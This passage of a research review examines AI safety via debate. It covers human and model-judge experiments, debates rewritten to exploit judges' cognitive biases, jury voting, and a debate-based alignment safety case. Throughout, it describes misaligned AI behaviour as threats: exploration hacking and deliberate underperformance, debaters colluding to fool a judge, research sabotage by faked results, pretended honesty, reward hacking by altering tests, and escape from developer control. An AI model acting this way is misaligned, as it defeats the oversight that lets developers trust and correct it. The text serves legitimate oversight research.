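The debate group also started unusually low, scoring ten points less than the consultancy group before any debate or consultancy had taken place. This initial difference accounts for just over half of the 18.8-point gap between the two groups' gains. The rest comes from the difference of nearly nine points between their final scores, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

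A fairer comparison separates people who were right at the start from those who were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Carro and colleagues report.

| Change of mind | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Began wrong, ended right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Began right, ended wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was that few people abandoned a right answer, probably because someone was there to defend it. It did not correct a larger share of wrong answers. If half of each group had started with the right answer, the same rates of switching answers would have produced final scores of about 62% after debate and 49% after consultancy. The debate group's low starting score therefore made its gain look larger and its final score look worse.

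This calculation still assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike. The researchers ran the protocols as separate experiments, and people in the consultancy experiment earned about a third less per hour, so they may have put in less effort.

Carro and colleagues ran many statistical tests, so some were likely to look significant by chance. To correct for this, they required stronger evidence from each test. The overall gain from debate remained significant after the correction (*p* = 0.028), but the separate gains for people with correct and wrong general beliefs did not. The experiment therefore does not establish that debate helps one group more than the other.

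The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is also weak. In another version, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. Their score of 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the first question, was not significantly above chance. The researchers point out that the score is almost the same as after an ordinary debate, but with so few people, the true difference could be more than ten points in either direction.

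The task may have favoured the honest debater. The researchers required the dishonest debater to stay consistent with the false general statement, so in the supersonic example it had to argue as if no such aircraft had ever worked reliably. The honest debater could reply with Concorde, which many people know. A dishonest debater might be harder to expose if it were free to tell a smaller lie. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources but did not have experts check them.

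### Model judges that already know the answer

The same debates did much less for AI judges. The table shows their accuracy when they had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
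| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so a debate could give them little new information and might persuade them to abandon a right answer. People had more to learn from the debates. This fits the results on short stories, where AI judges could not have learned the plot in training and benefited a lot from debate.

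To imitate people with a mistaken view, the researchers also instructed models to hold the true or the false general belief. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one, though neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers had told the models both to keep to an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, so the verdicts may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions more than how it weighed the arguments.

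The smaller models' verdicts also depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Without an assigned belief, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. The figures for Llama were 83.3% and 42.4%. Researchers can cancel this bias in an average by showing every debate in both orders, but it would still affect single verdicts.

### Debates written to exploit a bias

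In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the debaters did not know what the judge believed and were not told to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side does try to exploit them. The experiment used four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, and another accused an innocent suspect whom readers of the story had been most inclined to blame. Both had the same evidence and were told not to invent any.

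The researchers produced one ordinary debate per story, then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four rhetorical techniques, each aimed at a known bias in human judgment. They applied every technique to both the true side and the false side to separate its effect from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story.

In the researchers' main planned test, the techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which was clearly significant. Each technique had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 points, but none was significant individually, because only 72 to 76 people judged each kind. The experiment therefore cannot show which techniques work, or whether some work better than others.

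The 8.6-point effect is also an average of two very different results. The first speaker won 70.8% of the ordinary debates, 66.9% when it used a technique and 49.7% when its opponent used one. Compared with the ordinary debates, the techniques raised the second speaker's win rate by 21 points but didn't help the first speaker. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so this imbalance may be chance, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain.

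Before showing the debates to people, the researchers also selected them for their effect on AI judges. Six models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how much rhetoric matters in a typical debate. It may be a better guide to training, which also selects for whatever persuades a model judge. It also suggests that some of what persuades models persuades people too.

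Participants rarely noticed the manipulation. They reported biased reasoning in 55% of the manipulated debates, but also in 49% of the ordinary ones. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side. Those who did were less likely to vote for it (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else), but they were no better at finding the culprit. The manipulated side was right half the time, and in those debates distrusting it was a mistake. Neither familiarity with the technique nor experience of judging debates protected participants from it.

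Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They treat this as a bias towards the first speaker. But the speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the two in which the true side spoke first may have been easier, and the two explanations cannot be separated. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in those two stories, compared with 51% and 29% in the others.

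Judges whose explanations relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this difference came from a story about a stolen necklace, in which shoe marks pointed to the thief. In another story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, but the researchers have not tested it.

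### Whether the two October studies conflict

Carro and colleagues measured whether people were more accurate after a debate than before it, and concluded that debate helps people correct their judgments. Liu and colleagues measured whether the style of an argument affects who wins, and concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate. These results are compatible, because a judge can learn something from a debate and still be open to manipulation.

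People did not judge well in either study. In the detective debates, just over 51% of verdicts were right (calculated from the published figures), whether or not one side used a technique. Guessing between the two suspects would be right about 50% of the time, so even the ordinary debates barely helped. The techniques did not lower the average, because they helped the true side as often as the false one.

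The results are more worrying when combined. The honest side won 57.6% of the debates about technology. If a liar could gain 8.6 percentage points there by manipulating the judge, the honest side would win only 49%, and training would slightly favour lying. This is only an illustration, since the two experiments used different questions and debaters. An honest debater could also learn the same techniques, which might cancel the liar's advantage, but Liu and colleagues never let both sides use them in the same debate.

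The experiment did not compare debate with consultancy. It gives no reason to prefer consultancy, because a lone consultant could use the same rhetoric with nobody to answer it. It does show that giving an opponent the chance to reply is not enough to remove the effect of a manipulative style.

The studies differ on whether confident judges are more accurate. In the technology debates, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, so a developer might benefit from discarding the less confident verdicts. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. General knowledge may have given some judges good reason to be confident about real technologies, but all they could know about an invented crime was what the debaters told them. Developers would need to test whether confidence predicts accuracy for their own kind of question.

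### Juries and votes

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that using a diverse jury instead of a single judge might reduce the risk. This is based on Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper.

Systematic errors are especially dangerous in recursive debates, where the debaters narrow the dispute to a single claim. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of claims but always wrong about the other 5%. If a dishonest debater can steer the dispute to one of the claims in that 5%, the judge will decide wrongly despite being accurate on average. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that judges are reliable on the worst claim a debater can reach.

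A jury helps less when its members make the same mistakes. The figures below assume that each judge decides independently and the majority wins.

| Chance that each judge is right | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 29% |

When a question misleads most people, a larger jury is more likely to get it wrong. Adding judges helps correct random errors, but correcting errors that judges share requires judges with different weaknesses.

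Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining human judges. In two experiments, people read a debate, answered alone and then discussed the question, either with other people or with two AI models that argued opposite sides. To test voting, the researchers sorted existing participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. They also worked out a weighted vote, in which more confident judges counted for more.

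| Method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the simple majority vote and the weighted vote produced gains that were still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. As with single judges, the methods that gained had started lowest. The weighted vote's 65.3% is the best result in the human experiments and, unlike the single judges' 57.6%, looks better than guessing. But it was right in only two more of the 72 groups than the simple majority, so there is little evidence that weighting helps.

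Most of the improvement in the group votes came from the debate itself. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate, so voting seems to have added only four to seven percentage points. Voting also did not overcome mistaken beliefs that most of a group shared. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time in groups where most members began with the correct general belief, and 44% of the time where most began with the wrong one.

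Discussion among people did not improve their accuracy, but it raised their average confidence from 66 to 71. This increase would mislead a developer who used confidence to decide which verdicts to trust.

Discussion could make judges less accurate when they were copies of one model. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers gave two members one general belief and the third the opposite belief. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Almost all the loss came from panels whose majority held the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 93% to 82%, partly because the researchers counted a panel that failed to agree as wrong.

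When agreement was optional, copies of the same model still tended to adopt the majority's view. A lone judge with the true belief gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted the correct answer only 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven. The researchers also gave these panels' members different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. They did not test voting in mixed panels, although the human results suggest voting works better than discussion.

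## What practical use would still require

Before relying on a model trained by debate, a developer would need evidence about the training and the model's intended use as well as about the judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what that evidence would have to show. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The researchers conclude that their argument for safety is not strong with current techniques, and they wrote the sketch to identify what is missing.

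### Four claims and the evidence they lack

The sketch describes a hypothetical model, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside an AI company. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. It works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and receive a paper after perhaps 12 hours, for work that would take people one or two weeks. They then reset the data centre. A second copy of the model advises staff but cannot run code, and it would need a separate safety case covering risks such as manipulation.

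Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. Their argument has four main claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the model to debate almost as well as possible | Proof that affordable models can play this well, and evidence that training found the best strategy | No proof for realistic training methods, and no reliable way to show that the model is not holding back |
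| 2. A model that debates this well is almost always right | Proof that the protocol finds the truth when its judges are reliable, and tests of those judges | Little knowledge of people's systematic errors, or of how many real questions meet the proof's conditions |
| 3. The model stays as accurate in use | Continued training on debates about its work | A tested system that updates the model often enough |
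| 4. The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | A reliable estimate, and assurance that separate runs cannot coordinate |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from established engineering practice. In other safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify deploying a finished model.

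### Models that avoid what training would reward

The first claim has little support so far. Algorithms can quickly solve simple games whose moves fit in a table, but a debate in ordinary language is not such a game. When Guan and Hou trained very small models on prover-estimator debate, neither side learned much.

Buhl and colleagues think the main threat to this claim is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids some behaviour during training so that training will not reinforce it. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. Suppose a debater knows a winning counterargument but uses it in only one debate in a million. The counterargument would have about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a run of 100,000 debates. The model's reward could therefore level off even though it still had more to learn.

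In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on chosen tasks, and some of these models then resisted further reinforcement learning.

The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial rewards. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for it:

- **Sample a trusted model many times.** Its best attempts give a minimum for what the trained model should be able to find.
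- **Train one debater further while the other stays fixed.** If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing well.
- **Train another model to predict the benefit of more exploration.** A high prediction would suggest that training had missed something.

None of these is reliable yet, and the researchers expect to need new methods for examining how a model works internally. The approach has one advantage over looking directly for hidden goals, which are hard to define, because a developer can state precisely what it means to miss a reward. But it helps only if the reward is sound, because if the judge makes systematic errors, more exploration may help the model find them.

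Debaters could also cooperate to fool the judge. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They would therefore begin debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude.

### When the winning answer is also true

Debate is for questions with no answer key, so a developer cannot establish the second claim by comparing the model's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a debate that explores every argument and counterargument, with a simulated human judge deciding each one. The developer would have to show that this full debate finds the truth, and that a short debate along one line of argument gives almost the same result.

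The full debate could itself fail. Some true claims may rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising. An argument for a false claim may also look sound because a word changes meaning between steps, as happened in the physics debates. Cross-examination can expose the change in meaning, but prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination.

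Human judges also make errors, and their systematic ones matter most. The developer would have to measure the errors of both the judges and the model that imitates them. In mathematics, the developer can compare verdicts with known answers, but people may make different mistakes on questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased, though it is hard to see how a developer would list all such claims.

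*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that its new protocol is optimal for each individual question unless researchers assume more about the structure of human judgments. Further improvement may therefore depend on learning what structure those judgments have.

### Continued training and tolerable errors

A model that seemed honest in training might behave differently in use, either because its tasks have changed or because it was only pretending to be honest. The sketch proposes to keep training the model during use. Debaters would argue about every answer and action, and developers would regularly update the model using the results.

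This works only where errors are affordable. Let *v* be the most that a single bad decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions between updates, *T* the total number of decisions and *e* the error rate that remains after training. The sketch bounds the total loss, apart from constant factors, by

*v* × *k* × √*T* + *v* × *e* × *T*.

If the model makes 100 times as many decisions, the errors it makes while adapting to new situations increase only tenfold. Errors that the reward fails to catch increase a hundredfold, because continued training cannot remove them.

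For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that each of those errors is part of a deliberate plan. Suppose a model takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1%, and sabotage would take 50 bad actions in a single run. The average run would have ten, which is too few. But the average would be the same if one run in five had 50 bad actions and the others had none, so the developer would need to know how errors are spread across runs as well as how common they are.

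The sketch adds a final check: a model trained to find faults debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent debates, it would pass them all about once in 1,000 attempts. But a false paper that exploited a fixed bias in the judge might pass every time. The check would also reject some sound work, because a true paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all ten only 60% of the time.

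Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems probably will not have uses that tolerate errors. If a single action could be disastrous, training the model afterwards would be too late. One idea is to debate possible actions before the model takes them. In the nearer term, they hope carefully confined models could help with the alignment research needed for later systems.

### Why an AI judge has to stand in for people

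Developers already train models with both human and AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that AI labels can be unreliable, and that human labels are expensive and often collected in advance, so they may not cover what the model learns to do during training.

Debate is less established. Arcadia Alignment expects AI companies to become more likely to train with protocols like it as direct supervision gets harder. Google DeepMind's blog post presents debate as a research direction and does not report using it to train a released product. The DeepMind team expects future training to use current models as judges for the next generation.

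Practical use would mainly require faster judging. The DeepMind researchers note that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reinforcement learning requires verdicts on many such attempts while the model is still training. A debate could point the judge to the important part, but even five-minute verdicts would be slow if a training run required hundreds of thousands of them.

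Cost is a related problem. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, a model judged about 50,000 complete debates on one question for roughly $3 in computing time, giving each verdict in a single token without writing out its reasoning. The same number of human verdicts would cost about $875,000 at the $17.50 that the Upwork participants earned for each carefully researched answer.

If models do most of the judging, the DeepMind researchers would have people design the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael expected debate to need much more human involvement, because models had not been very good at debating or judging. He thought getting a competitive result might take as much investment as companies had put into RLHF.

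*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a way to use an expensive judge sparingly. A cheaper auditor screens each answer and flags suspicious ones. The judge, which could be a person or a debate, reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. If the auditor flags 50 answers out of 1,000 and the judge reviews 5% of the others, the judge reviews about 98 in total. But a wrong answer that the auditor misses has only a 5% chance of review. The judge may also be less accurate on the selected answers than on ordinary ones, and accuracy can change as the models adapt.

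### Test sets with wrong labels or easy questions

Researchers can measure whether debate works only if they know the right answers, and many test sets are not reliable enough. Elasky and colleagues often found errors in automatically generated labels. They abandoned BigCodeBench, APPS and Omni-MATH because of poor answer quality. Wen and colleagues used APPS for the programming task in their experiment on misleading answers.

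Label errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 problems right, and the answer key misclassifies 5% of both the right and the wrong solutions. The key will mark about 95 solutions as wrong, and half of those will be right. A judge who approves these correct solutions will seem to have been fooled, and a critic who invents faults in them will seem to have caught an error.

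Elasky and colleagues ruled out other test sets, including ZebraLogic, HumanEval+ and the first version of ARC-AGI, because their models already solved nearly everything except the mislabelled questions. With so few real errors left, a critic has little chance to help. Researchers can move to harder problems, but experts then need longer to check the answer key.

### Long tasks and matters of judgement

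Most of the trials used short questions with one right answer, but people most need help judging work that nobody can score automatically. A coding agent, for instance, should write code that passes its tests and that other people can maintain. Elasky and colleagues do not know whether their results on code, logic and mathematics will apply to such work.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks without clear standards of success "fuzzy". Some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can agree that a picture contains a bus even if they cannot define exactly what a bus is. The difficult ones are those on which human judgement is also systematically wrong.

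Some tasks require a judge to combine evidence that a new model is safe. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all share the same flaw, the chance is still 10%. Even if debaters establish every test result correctly, the judge could have no good way to tell which figure is closer to the truth. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a reason that existing debate protocols may not work for automated alignment research.

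The DeepMind researchers suggest experimenting on fuzzy tasks with small models, using a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in the training in place of an answer key. This would show whether debate brings a weak judge's verdicts closer to a strong judge's, but it would not reveal mistakes that both judges make.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

A judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of a protocol even with a good answer key, because it depends partly on which answers the models choose to defend. Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose comparing protocols by the agent score difference, the extra reward a model gets for defending the truth.

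Their published results use a version of the measure that avoids infinite scores:

agent score difference = 2 × (*p*ₜ − *p*𝒻).

Here *p*ₜ and *p*𝒻 are the probabilities the judge gives the true and the false answer when a model argues for each. The score ranges from −2 to 2, and a positive score means that a model does better by arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
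|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The single-argument setup, a simple stand-in for RLHF, rewarded honesty no more than having the judge decide without hearing any argument. Debate did best, but it was only slightly better than the judge alone. The scores imply that the judge gave the right answer an average probability of 81% when deciding alone and about 85% after debates in which both sides wrote at the same time.

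Sudhir and colleagues also found that honesty was a greater advantage in debates between more persuasive models. This trend is encouraging, but it rests on only five combinations of models and tools, all tested on grade-school mathematics.

The measure relies on models to lie convincingly when researchers tell them to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might lie differently. The measure is also an average, and Sudhir and colleagues recommend studying the worst cases too, because a single piece of insecure code could be enough for a model to escape its developer's control.

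### Why researchers disagree about debate's prospects

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team argues that debate has a better chance than other remedies of keeping up as models improve, because it uses the model's own abilities to help its judge. The researchers suspect that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will eventually exploit the judge's flaws unless something prevents it. They also hope that catching small offences will prevent larger ones, since a coding agent that earns rewards by altering its tests might learn more generally that the end justifies the means.

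Buhl and colleagues are hopeful because a safety case can combine several independent arguments, so debate could be useful even if its own argument has flaws. They also think that companies planning to hand alignment research to AI systems will need some way to supervise it. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment think cheap experiments can identify poor protocols before anyone pays for a full training run. They start with checkable tasks because a method that fails on those will almost certainly fail on fuzzy ones, although success on checkable tasks would not guarantee success on fuzzy ones.

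Three of the four people who wrote the AISI sketch also helped write *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which gives some of the strongest reasons for doubt. Its argument holds even if no model tries to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and systems with the same training may repeat one another's. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but developers of a very capable model might discover them only after deploying it.

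*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical and considers it premature to rank oversight methods for AI agents in production. One alternative to debate, rewarding a model for each correct step in its reasoning, has done well in mathematics, where people or software can check the steps. Open-ended work often has no labels showing which steps are correct.

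Michael's more basic doubt is that a truthful model might still not do what people want. A person's instructions may leave out something important, and an outside judge cannot reward the model for respecting a wish that nobody expressed. Letting the person act as the judge would help only partly, because people can be wrong about what they want, and the ideal judge, a wiser version of the same person, does not exist.
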